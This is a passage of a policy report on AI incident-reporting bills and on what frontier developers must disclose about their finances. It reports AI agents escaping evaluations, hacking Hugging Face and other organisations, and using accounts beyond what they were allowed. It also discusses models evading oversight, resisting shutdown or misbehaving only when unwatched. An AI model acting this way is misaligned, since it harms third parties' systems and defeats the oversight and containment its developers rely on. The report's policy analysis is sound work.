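OpenAI also set the dates the review covered. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives them as 7 to 13 July. METR gives them as 26 June to 13 July, but says nearly all the transcripts it reviewed dated from 7 July or later. Both ranges omit the sightings in May and the attack on OpenAI's own network that ended on 19 July.

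Within those limits, the researchers got a lot of access. They read about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. OpenAI invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data. However, they could not run the main model, which OpenAI said was unavailable to its own researchers too. METR had argued that a thorough investigation requires running every model involved and searching the training data for similar incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

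OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the scope and terms of the work. METR says that, apart from removals noted in the report, OpenAI took out nothing that mattered to its conclusions. It also admits that it drafted the report knowing that a harsh one might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. METR stands by its findings, and I see no reason to doubt them, but the admission shows that investigators have an incentive to be lenient when the company under investigation controls access. The transcripts were also so long that the researchers delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and they warn that its analysis was often unreliable.

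The deadline for reporting an incident runs from its discovery, so the most important question is when the company knew. The main public source on this is OpenAI's own report, in which the company concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response and says it is still reviewing how it handled them. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that METR's report was good but hardly touched on OpenAI's failures as an organisation.

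Government investigators could ask about those failures. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into the hack, but Mission Local's September article reports no findings from it. Members of Congress had by then demanded key records from OpenAI, "to little avail". If Snow's reading of SB 53 is right, Bonta cannot seek a penalty for failing to report and would need other grounds, such as the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

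### How the other break-ins came out

Runaway agents had other victims besides Hugging Face in 2026. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April ("Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests", Anadolu Agency, July 2026). Meta disclosed a similar breakout ("OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought", The Next Web). In September, Reuters tied OpenAI to agents that had hijacked a German website in May, an incident OpenAI had not disclosed. The day before OpenAI admitted to the Hugging Face attack, it had also revealed that a different unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

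Each lag in the table runs from the start of the event to the first public disclosure. The table lists the parts of the Hugging Face affair separately because they became public at different times.

| Case | Event | Public disclosure | Lag | Who revealed it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July | 5 days | Victim |
| OpenAI's responsibility for it | 11–13 July | 21 July | 10 days | Developer |
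| Agents' use of accounts on other services during the same attack | 9–13 July | 28 July | 19 days | Developer |
| Message boards during OpenAI's training runs | From 12 May | 5 August | 85 days | Developer |
| OpenAI model posting to GitHub | Date not given | 20 July | Unknown | Developer |
| Anthropic models breaching three organisations | From April | 30 July | 3 to 4 months for the earliest | Developer |
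| Meta's breakout | Date not given | July or August | Unknown | Developer |
| German website | May | September | About 4 months | Press |

None of these disclosures came from a mandatory report. The Next Web, citing Politico, says the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta cases all fell outside California's rules, and Mission Local says the same of the German website. GovAI found that the public learned of the recent incidents only through independent research and through disclosures by AI firms, victims and government evaluators.

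The fastest disclosure came from Hugging Face, a victim that had noticed the attack and had customers to warn. When no victim had spoken publicly, the known delays before disclosure lasted months. This is consistent with developers disclosing sooner when someone else is about to, but there are so few cases that it could easily be chance. Hugging Face is an unusual victim because it has its own security team and AI tools for analysing an attack. A small business whose website starts behaving oddly may never find out that an AI agent was responsible.

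Disclosures also seem to prompt other disclosures. Anthropic's incidents went back to April, but it didn't announce them until nine days after OpenAI's admission. Perhaps the news led the company to check its logs and find something it had missed. It might also have known for some time and decided that staying silent had become riskier. A new reporting duty would help much more in the second case, because a company can't report what it hasn't detected.

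The disclosure delays can't settle this because they are counted from the event, not from the day the company found out. OpenAI admitted to the Hugging Face attack ten days after the break-in and 16 days after the compromise it found on 5 July, but only one day after it made the connection. Critics and defenders of the company could therefore cite different figures, all of them accurate.

The biggest problem with the table is that it contains only cases that somebody revealed, so it can't show how many others there were. It also makes disclosure look faster than it is, because a break-in from May 2026 that takes a year to emerge can't appear in a list drawn up in 2026. KQED noted in July that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have disclosed containment failures. It warned that silence from the others, including Meta, didn't mean they had none, and Meta disclosed one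 within weeks.

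## What would the new proposals make developers report or publish?

The main proposals would make AI developers report many more failures than today's laws do, including failures that hurt nobody. Almost all of these reports would stay confidential. None of the federal bills had become law by December 2026.

### Moran's bill: seven days to tell the Commerce Department

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) comes from Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. It deals with incident reports and almost nothing else, because Moran thinks a narrow bill could pass faster than a broad one, according to PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026). A developer would have seven days to notify the Department of Commerce once it knows, or reasonably believes, that one of these has occurred:

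- A model behaves as if it is trying to evade human oversight, deceive the people running it, get around safeguards, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access to systems.
- Someone steals a model's weights or makes a credible attempt to, or the model tries to copy them out itself.
- A model has capabilities that could seriously help with cyberattacks or with weapons of mass destruction.
- A model shows, unprompted, that it can greatly accelerate AI research, and the developer believes this could have serious implications for security or public safety.
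- A near miss occurs involving any of the above.

Developers would have to report some dangerous abilities before anyone has misused them. The Commerce Department would decide which models the law covers and could include models that only employees use.

The near-miss clause applies only when something other than the developer's own safeguards prevented the harm. For example, if an agent stole passwords to a power company's network but the company happened to change them that night, the developer would have to report a near miss. If the developer's monitoring software had blocked the agent, the clause would not apply, but the developer would probably still have to report the incident as an attempt to gain unauthorised access.

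If a report reveals an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, Commerce would have to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours. Customers and the public would receive nothing, because the bill exempts the reports from federal, state and local disclosure laws. Commerce could demand records to check whether a company had complied, but the bill does not require an independent investigation of what went wrong.

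The fines are much larger than California's. They go up to $2 million per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately, so a company that filed 100 days late could owe $200 million. If it had a one-in-five chance of being caught, the expected fine would be up to $40 million, compared with $200,000 under California's law.

Moran introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) on 25 June, and it went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. LegiScan lists him as its only sponsor.

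### The FRONTIER Act and the draft behind it

In early June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft combined incident reporting with whistleblower protections, independent verification and a three-year limit on state AI laws. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) presented it as a way to "federalize" the laws of California, New York and Illinois. IAPP's *A view from DC* found its reporting rules remarkably similar to the states', but with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

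On 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, the same two members introduced the core of the draft as the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It copies California's four reporting triggers but removes the requirement of death or injury from two of them. A developer would have to report any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, including theft, and any loss of control of a model, even if nobody was hurt. Of the other two triggers, deception doesn't require harm, but a materialised catastrophic risk does.

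The bill would cover many near misses, such as an agent that escapes but does no damage, though it has no separate category for them. Unlike Moran's bill, it would not cover a failed attempt to steal model weights.

Developers would have to report an incident within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe it occurred, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and to any state attorneys general who choose to receive them. Incidents during internal use would have to be reported too. The reporting duty and the fines would apply to every developer above the computing threshold, whereas the states fine only large developers.

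A report has to contain little more than the date, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use, unless the Under Secretary requires more by regulation. Outside scrutiny depends on the company's size. A "very large" developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. It must hire a licensed verification organisation to assess its safety practices at least every six months. The Under Secretary may order an extra assessment after an incident, but only of a very large developer.

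The *FRONTIER Act* had 11 co-sponsors from both parties in November (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). It was still pending in committee in September (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

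The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then will lapse. Democrats won both houses in November, but in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) found it unclear what their AI legislation would look like.

### Narrower bills and proposals from outside Congress

Moran also joined Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, in introducing the AI Kill Switch Act. It would give developers 15 days to report covered incidents to the Department of Homeland Security, which could order a shutdown. The bill would exclude anything that happens during structured testing and cover only systems offered to third parties, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It was still in committee in late November.

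Senator Maria Cantwell has published a framework that would have developers promptly report incidents such as losing control of autonomous agents or the failure of critical safeguards. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* describes a voluntary programme that would contribute to a national database of AI flaws. A Utah bill with a 15-day deadline died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). The bill's author plans to reintroduce it.

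GovAI's September brief goes beyond any of the bills on investigations. It makes seven recommendations:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever runs it.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
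6. Try out safe harbours, which protect a company from some penalties if it reports early and candidly.
7. Make developers plan and carry out fixes, and share the lessons across the industry.

Several of these respond to problems in the Hugging Face case, such as OpenAI's control over what the outside investigators could examine. The brief has no legal force.

*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment study published in November, focuses more on making California's existing law work. It treats incident reports mainly as evidence governments can use to write better policy. Its summary does not propose an alternative list of events that would trigger a report.

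Anthropic and OpenAI have also sent California their own proposals under Governor Newsom's executive order N-9-26. The Next Web reported that OpenAI wanted the state to toughen a law the company had once fought.

### The July break-in under each proposal

The deadlines in the table run from 5 July, when OpenAI found that its agents had compromised an internal service. The agents reached Hugging Face six days later.

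| Proposal | Report required? | Reason | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Almost certainly, if Commerce had designated the models | Agents gained unauthorised access to systems | 12 July |
| FRONTIER Act | Probably | Loss of control, which the bill does not define | 8 July |
| Great American AI Act draft | Probably not | Triggers similar to the states' | None |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Probably not | The break-in began in structured testing | None |
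| Cantwell's framework | Probably | Loss of control over autonomous agents | "Promptly" |
| GovAI's recommendations | Yes | They cover incidents during evaluations | Not specified |

Moran's bill has its own exception for tests, but OpenAI would struggle to use it. The exception applies only if the behaviour was elicited solely by an evaluation designed to elicit it, the model is not in production, and the behaviour doesn't indicate what the model would do once deployed. The hacking test called only for attacks on a target program, and one of the two models involved was already on sale.

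The reporting period could have started even earlier, when OpenAI saw agents reaching the internet without permission in late May. Under Moran's bill, a company would have to report this whether or not it understood the significance. A report in early June would have given officials more than a month to ask questions before the attack.

### What the public would see

The FRONTIER Act would keep incident reports confidential, even though Rep. Lori Trahan's office quoted Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor promoting the bill, as saying that OpenAI's containment failure was the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". Only staff with a specific need to know and any state attorneys general who opt in would see the reports. Congress and the President would get an anonymised yearly summary, starting in January 2028.

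The bill creates a public list of large developers that have registered, but the list doesn't show which of them have had incidents. A hospital choosing an AI supplier could learn from it that a company trains frontier models, though the hospital would probably know that already.

The FRONTIER Act's rule on audits and assessments comes closest of any provision in these bills to public naming. Large developers must post a redacted version of their yearly audit on their websites, including any material departures from their safety framework. Very large ones must also post their redacted assessments, which describe any failures and weaknesses the verifier found. If a verifier wrote that a developer's test environment had leaked, customers might eventually read about it with the company named. It isn't clear whether a developer would have to publish an extra assessment ordered after an incident,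 because the publication rule refers only to the regular reports.

Moran's bill would not make anything public, and none of GovAI's seven recommendations is to publish incidents by name. Any deterrent effect from bad publicity would therefore depend mostly on victims, journalists and voluntary announcements.

### Too many reports or too few

Moran's clause on model behaviour has no minimum level of seriousness, so it could produce a huge number of reports. If a developer ran a million agent sessions a week and the agent tried to get around a restriction in 0.1% of them, the developer would file 1,000 reports a week. If an official spent an hour on each, the department would need 25 full-time staff to read one company's filings, and a report about a real escape could go unread among the trivial ones.

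The argument for requiring reports of small failures is that nobody knows in advance which ones will matter. OpenAI's May sightings looked minor until July. Wei and Heim also list uses for reports besides emergency response, namely finding new risks, testing whether safeguards work and estimating risks for insurance. Insurers would learn more from reports of thousands of small failures than from reports of two disasters.

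A sensible compromise would be to require fast reports of serious incidents and periodic totals for routine ones. Moran's bill might allow this, because it would require Commerce to minimise duplication and "undue reporting burden", but its seven-day limit applies to every reportable activity. The FRONTIER Act is too vague about what counts as "loss of control". A company could read the term as covering every agent that opens a blocked website, or only an agent that staff can't shut down.

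Companies could also report fewer incidents without becoming safer. The deadlines start when a developer learns of an incident, so a developer that monitors its agents poorly will have less to report than one that monitors them closely. A developer might also train away the misbehaviour its monitors catch and end up with a model that misbehaves only when it isn't being watched. GovAI's proposals on preserving data and investigating incidents would help with these problems more than a shorter deadline would.

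### Lawsuits and safe harbours

Lawyers will usually advise a company whose AI agent has just broken into another company's systems to write down as little as possible. Kolt and colleagues therefore propose safe harbours from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. For voluntary schemes, they also suggest a kind of bond that developers pay upfront and get back in instalments as long as they take part in good faith.

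Under Moran's bill, nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer that filed it, and no government could use the information in it to regulate that developer or bring an enforcement action against it. The bill makes exceptions for responding to a danger and for enforcing the reporting duty itself. A developer could still be held liable based on evidence from other sources.

One objection is that this protects companies that deserve punishment. If OpenAI had sent Commerce a full account of the July attack under this bill, California's Attorney General could not have used it in his investigation. He would have had to get the same facts from another source, such as Hugging Face or METR's published report. A company could exploit this by attaching everything it has to its report. Officials would then have to show that they learned each fact independently.

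The protection also covers late reports, so a company that files three months late could be fined for the delay, but its report still couldn't be used in court. GovAI's version, which rewards candid and early reports and starts as a pilot program, seems better designed because it gives companies a reason to report quickly. NASA's confidential reporting system for pilots is a precedent for protecting people who report, but a frontier developer has far more lawyers and far more to gain from immunity than a pilot does.

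### Trade secrets and redaction

Some details of an incident should stay secret, at least for a while. The agents in July used previously unknown security flaws, and describing them publicly before anyone had fixed them would have helped other attackers. Developers also have legitimate trade secrets, such as how they train a model.

The FRONTIER Act lets a company redact the documents it must publish, but the company must describe and justify the redactions. In the assessments of very large developers, redactions may go only as far as is reasonably necessary, and the Under Secretary must review a disputed one within 30 days of an official's request. These limits are a real check on overuse, but the permitted grounds for redaction include protecting the developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms". Explaining why a safeguard failed means describing such a mechanism, so a company could try to redact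 the explanation, which is the part readers most need.

The case for redacting technical details is stronger than the case for hiding the whole incident. A notice giving the company's name, the date and one sentence on what happened would reveal few technical secrets, and officials could delay it until the company had fixed the flaw. Neither Moran's bill nor the FRONTIER Act requires such a notice.

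### Rules that large firms help to write

Large developers can more easily afford compliance, and they have more influence over what the rules require. If reporting and monitoring cost $2 million a year, that is 4% of revenue for a company earning $50 million and 0.02% for one earning $10 billion. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by requiring audits only of large developers and ongoing assessments only of very large ones. Its basic reporting duty applies regardless of revenue, but a company that can pay for a training run above the threshold isn't a typical small business.

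Experts move between AI companies and the groups that advise on regulating them. By the time *Trust but Verify* appeared, one of its writers had joined Anthropic, a member of its advisory group had joined OpenAI, and another writer had joined the California office that receives incident reports. These moves give readers a reason to check who benefits from each recommendation, though they don't show that anyone slanted the study, which discloses all three. Few people outside the industry understand frontier models well enough to write such a study.

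Large firms could gain most from a federal law that blocks stricter state ones. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in incident reporting, audits and risk transparency. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the June draft turned a floor into "a federal ceiling", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). LawAI called the draft the best federal attempt so far but opposed passing it as written. It wanted narrower limits on state laws and somewhat stronger federal powers.

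Industry groups reply that conflicting state rules hurt small companies most. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argued this at a December panel covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). The argument may well be true of AI law in general, since legislatures have introduced hundreds of different bills. It is less convincing for incident reporting, because the three state laws cover only a handful of developers and use nearly identical triggers.

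On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that would turn the FRONTIER Act's limit on state laws into a minimum standard, leaving more protective state laws in force. California could then presumably adopt the 48-hour deadline that Newsom's advisers want, while the bill's broader triggers would replace the state's current ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that the full text was still unavailable.

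## What must an AI developer reveal about its finances?

What an AI developer must reveal about its finances in the United States depends almost entirely on who owns it. A company with publicly traded shares must publish audited accounts and announce certain kinds of trouble within days. A private company can keep its accounts from the public. A laboratory inside a larger group has to reveal only what matters to the group's investors. These rules come from securities law, which protects people who buy shares. No American law seems to require a company to disclose its finances simply because it builds AI. The state safety laws use revenue to decide which developers count as large, but they don't require a developer to disclose whether it can pay its bills.

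Frontier developers include all three kinds of company. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sold shares to the public in November 2026. OpenAI is still private. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, the former xAI is part of SpaceX, and Meta has its own AI laboratory. All three parent companies are listed.

### What a listed company must publish

A listed American company files accounts every quarter with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the agency that regulates share markets, and an outside auditor checks the annual accounts. The company must also discuss how much cash it needs and where it expects to get it. In September 2025, President Trump called for half-yearly reports instead of quarterly ones, which would let a company in financial trouble go longer without disclosing it.

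The accounts must include a *going-concern warning* if there is substantial doubt that the company can keep operating. Managers must judge whether the company will probably be unable to pay what it owes over the year after it issues the accounts. Suppose a developer has $2 billion in cash, expects $3 billion from customers and owes $6 billion over that year, leaving it $1 billion short. A plan to fill the gap counts only if managers will probably carry it out and it will probably work. A signed credit line would usually count, but hoping to find new investors usually wouldn't. If the plan counts, the accounts must still describe the problem and the plan, but they can leave out the words "substantial doubt".

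The one-year limit is a serious weakness in the case of AI developers, because they sign contracts for computing power many years ahead. A developer could owe modest sums for 12 months and then more than it can pay in month 14, and its accounts would not have to include a warning.

Listed companies must also describe the main risks to investors. Their lawyers have reason to include too many, since a company is harder to sue over a risk it disclosed. The prospectus for Anthropic's share sale contains 88 risk factors over 93 pages, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. The first is that the company's models have behaved in "unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways". The list is a good guide to what could go wrong, but not to how likely each risk is.

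Some news can't wait for the next quarterly report. A listed company has four business days to announce any of these events:

- It enters bankruptcy or receivership.
- A default or similar event makes a material debt due early.
- It concludes that it has had a material cybersecurity incident.

A bankruptcy notice comes too late to help most customers. A notice that the developer's debt has fallen due early can come sooner, because loan contracts often let the lender demand its money back if, say, the borrower's cash falls below an agreed minimum. But lenders often agree to wait in exchange for a fee, and then the developer doesn't have to give this notice.

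The cybersecurity rule is poorly suited to incidents caused by AI agents. It covers unauthorised events that endanger the company's own systems or the information on them. If a listed developer's agent broke into a hospital's systems without harming the developer's own, the rule probably wouldn't apply, however bad the damage. The rule would more likely have covered the agents' takeover of OpenAI's internal service in July 2026, if OpenAI had been listed and had judged the incident material.

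Even a listed company doesn't have to disclose everything that investors would like to know. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that silence alone does not violate the SEC's main anti-fraud rule. An investor who sues under that rule has to show that the omission made something the company said misleading.

### A laboratory inside a larger group

The test of materiality applies to the whole group, which in Alphabet's case includes search, advertising and cloud businesses as well as its AI laboratory. If the laboratory overspent by $3 billion, that would equal about 3% of Alphabet's 2024 profit of roughly $100 billion. Accountants often use 5% as a first rough test of materiality, although SEC staff have warned them against relying on any percentage alone. The same $3 billion would have been nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's 2025 revenue.

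Corporate groups must publish separate figures for their main lines of business, generally once a line reaches 10% of the group's revenue, profit or assets. But these lines follow how managers run the company, so a laboratory that serves several businesses may not have its own. Alphabet has put much of its shared AI research in a residual category called "Alphabet-level activities". Meta has reported two lines, one for its apps and one for headsets and similar devices. A reader can't tell from either company's figures whether its laboratory is in trouble. SpaceX has much less revenue than Alphabet or Meta, so it would find a $3 billion problem harder to leave out.

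Governments can choose whether to make private AI developers publish their finances. Britain requires private companies to file public accounts, even if they belong to a foreign group. Outsiders learned from these accounts that DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019 and that Alphabet had forgiven £1.1 billion of its debt. But DeepMind earned its revenue from other Alphabet companies, so its reported loss depended partly on what the group chose to pay it.

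An AI lab with a rich parent company is unlikely to go bankrupt, but the parent may decide to stop funding it. If Alphabet closed a model that brought in $500 million a year, the closure would matter a great deal to the hospitals and schools using it. It might not matter to Alphabet's shareholders, so securities law might not require Alphabet to warn customers.

### How Anthropic's accounts became public

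A company that wants to sell shares to the public must first file a registration statement, which contains its prospectus. It can begin with a confidential draft, which the SEC reads and often asks it to change. The company must publish the statement and all of its drafts at least 15 days before it starts pitching to investors, as AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* explains. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a draft. It published its filing on 26 October, so the SEC had the draft for almost five months before the public did.

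The SEC reviews whether a company has disclosed what the rules require, but it does not vouch for the business. An unsound company can therefore sell shares if it discloses its problems. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) warns that the SEC has neither approved the shares nor passed judgment on the accuracy of the prospectus.

Anthropic did not fill in the most important table, which lists its contractual obligations, until 2 November, 16 days before it set the price of its shares. The National Law Review found that the table was blank in the first confidential draft, in five confidential amendments and in the public version of 26 October. The obligations came to $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for computing power and infrastructure. The SEC dropped its requirement for such a table in 2020, although a company's accounts must still show many of the same obligations.

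Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, and they began trading on the Nasdaq the next day. The $81.3 billion sale was the largest initial share sale on record, ahead of SpaceX's $75 billion sale in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Part of that money went to existing shareholders who were selling. A separate sale to business partners, including Nvidia and Microsoft, raised another $26 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Anthropic now has the duties of a listed company, and its first annual report should be due by the end of March 2027.

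### Why a $104 billion loss was a poor sign of distress

Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026. The net loss includes both the operating loss, which is what the company lost by running its business, and the effects of how it finances itself, so those two figures alone could mislead a reader about how close the company is to collapse. The table combines figures that Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*, Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* and The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* reported from several versions of the prospectus.

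| Period | Revenue | Operating loss | Net loss | Cash and short-term investments at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | $8.1 billion | About $42 billion | $20.3 billion |
| January to June 2026 | $16.3 billion | $0.7 billion | $80.7 billion | $131.7 billion |
| July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $0.6 billion | $23.3 billion | $131.8 billion |

The net loss nearly doubled between 2025 and the first half of 2026, while the operating loss fell by more than 90% and cash holdings grew sixfold.

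Most of the net loss comes from *convertible notes*, which are loans the lender can swap for shares. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) puts the non-cash accounting charge on these notes and similar instruments at about $94.3 billion for the nine months.

For example, a company might borrow $1 billion and let the lender swap the loan for 10 million shares worth $100 each. If the shares rise to $300, the lender's claim is worth $3 billion. A company that carries the loan at current value records the $2 billion increase as a loss. If the shares later fall to $150, the claim shrinks to $1.5 billion and the company records a gain of $1.5 billion.

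This part of the result gets worse when investors become more optimistic and better when they lose confidence. A developer nearing financial distress could therefore report a net profit.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also dismisses the loss, because he regards the notes as effectively already converted. He points out that Anthropic had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year and still held about $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. He calls the company profitable, which goes slightly beyond the accounts, since they show a small operating loss for the same six months.

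The third-quarter operating loss of $567 million also needs careful reading, because it included a $2 billion non-cash charge for a donation-matching programme, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss as $895 billion computing commitments raise IPO concerns*. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Other costs reflected real spending, including $5 billion of computing power that Anthropic bought at short notice and at much higher prices because customers wanted more than it had reserved. A few days before these results, Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research Partners, had warned that Anthropic's profitability might not last.

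### Which figures give a better warning

Whether a company can pay its bills depends on how much cash it has and when the bills are due. At the end of September, Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments and $69.8 billion of commitments due over the next 12 months. It could have met those commitments almost twice over without any new revenue, though it also had salaries and other costs to pay. Investors were about to give it tens of billions more, so on these figures it was nowhere near financial distress.

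The later years are harder to judge. A common measure of financial safety is *runway*, the time until the cash runs out at the current rate of loss. This measure is meaningless for Anthropic because its spending is going to rise steeply. At the third quarter's operating loss, its cash would last 58 years. The Standard reports that about $447.5 billion of the commitments fall before the end of 2030. Subtracting the first year leaves about $378 billion over 39 months, or an average of $116 billion a year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year.

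The company therefore has to grow a lot, raise more money or renegotiate. Growth on that scale isn't far-fetched for a company whose revenue rose 47% in one quarter. But everything else depends on that assumption, and a going-concern test would barely cover it, because only about 8% of the commitments fall due within a year.

An amendment on 10 November raised the total to $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due in the first year. Neither the original total nor the amended one includes the $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under contracts without a fixed price.

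A few other details in the prospectus would help an outsider spot trouble early:

- **Whether the company can cancel.** An earlier count put Anthropic's infrastructure commitments at $518 billion or more over ten years. It could not cancel about 80% of them, or owed the money whether or not it used the capacity, according to 24 Chasa's *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата*, which cites Reuters.
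- **What its loans cost if sales disappoint.** Anthropic can pay some of its equipment leases by issuing up to $42 billion of notes to the chip company Broadcom. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*, a summary of a Fortune article, gives the interest rate as 9%, rising to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions. On $10 billion of notes, the difference is $400 million a year, and it would fall due just when money was already short.
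- **How easily customers can leave.** Five customers provided about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and many large clients have no long-term contract.
- **Whether suppliers can deliver.** Some of the computing power depends on partners borrowing enough to buy the chips.

A customer could check these figures every quarter in about an hour. If Anthropic began paying its leases with notes instead of cash, for instance, the customer would have reason to ask why.

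### What outsiders can learn about OpenAI

OpenAI has also been preparing a share sale, 24 Chasa reported, but it put off its listing. If it has given the SEC a confidential draft, as Anthropic did, the agency has a detailed account of OpenAI's finances that customers can't read. OpenAI may never have to publish that account if it doesn't go ahead with the sale.

In the meantime, outsiders have only partial information. Mint reports that OpenAI's losses deepened while Anthropic made a small operating profit in the second quarter. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes an OpenAI income statement in which close to half of the $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft, which also owns part of OpenAI. This is useful because a supplier that is also an owner may tolerate late payment, or may use a cash shortage to demand a bigger stake.

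Listed companies' filings sometimes contain information about private companies. Before Anthropic published its accounts, Amazon reported a $12.3 billion gain in one quarter that came mainly from its Anthropic stock. A competitor's prospectus disclosed what was then Anthropic's largest known contract, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. But such filings cover what matters to the company filing them, and Amazon's gain doesn't show how many months of cash Anthropic has left.

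Big investors and lenders can insist on seeing a private company's accounts before they hand over money, and the anti-fraud rules cover private share sales too. Customers, most employees and the public don't get to see the accounts. They have a few general protections, since bankruptcy filings are public and federal law makes most large employers give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs, but these filings and notices usually come after the financial trouble has become severe.

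A private company can also become very large without having to publish accounts. Congress generally requires a company with more than $10 million in assets to start filing public reports once a class of its shares has 2,000 owners, or 500 owners who don't qualify as wealthy or expert investors. But a fund with thousands of investors can count as one owner, and employees who received their shares as pay don't count. Above $10 million in assets, the requirement doesn't depend on the company's size or on how many hospitals and agencies rely on it.

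### Proposals to reveal more

Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts has written to OpenAI to ask about its finances and whether it might want government help. OpenAI does not have to answer, because a single senator's letter has no legal force. A Senate committee, however, can issue subpoenas. Warren is the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee and her party won the Senate in November, so she may soon be able to ask the same questions as the committee's chair. Even then, the committee would decide whether to publish the answers, and the answers would show OpenAI's financial condition at only one moment.

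Under the AI Bubble Transparency Act, a bill in Congress, officials would collect information on how much lenders and investors have at stake in AI, but not on the developers' own finances. They might learn that a bank had lent $5 billion to a data-centre company whose only tenant was an AI developer, without learning that the developer had four months of cash left.

That information would still be valuable, because nobody can see from one company's accounts how the risks are spread. In October, a group of banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to put $63 billion into a new company that will buy Broadcom's chips and equipment and lease them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying and the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the outstanding amount, Broadcom has promised to pay the difference. For example, if $40 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $19 billion, Broadcom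 would pay $10 billion and the lenders would lose $11 billion. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, warned that guarantees like this may protect individual lenders while concentrating risk in the wider financial system. Officials worried about a financial crisis therefore need to add up all such arrangements, while a hospital choosing an AI supplier needs to know about that particular supplier.

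A paper from the Social Science Research Council, a research nonprofit, proposes using the SEC's disclosure system for AI. The SEC already has reporting forms, auditors and penalties, and it publishes what it receives with the company's name attached, which none of the state incident-reporting systems do. Anthropic's prospectus is some evidence that SEC disclosure can cover safety as well as finances. In it, Anthropic disclosed that it was considering changes to its main safety policy that would require human review of some research decisions, and estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service.

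However, Mowshowitz thinks the same prospectus greatly downplays the danger from advanced AI. A company is unlikely to be candid about that danger in a document meant to sell shares. Disclosure through the SEC would also miss OpenAI while it stays private, unless Congress extended the duty to private developers. And as long as companies have to disclose only what is material to investors, a laboratory inside Alphabet could have serious trouble that never appears in the group's filings.

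### No duty to warn a safety regulator

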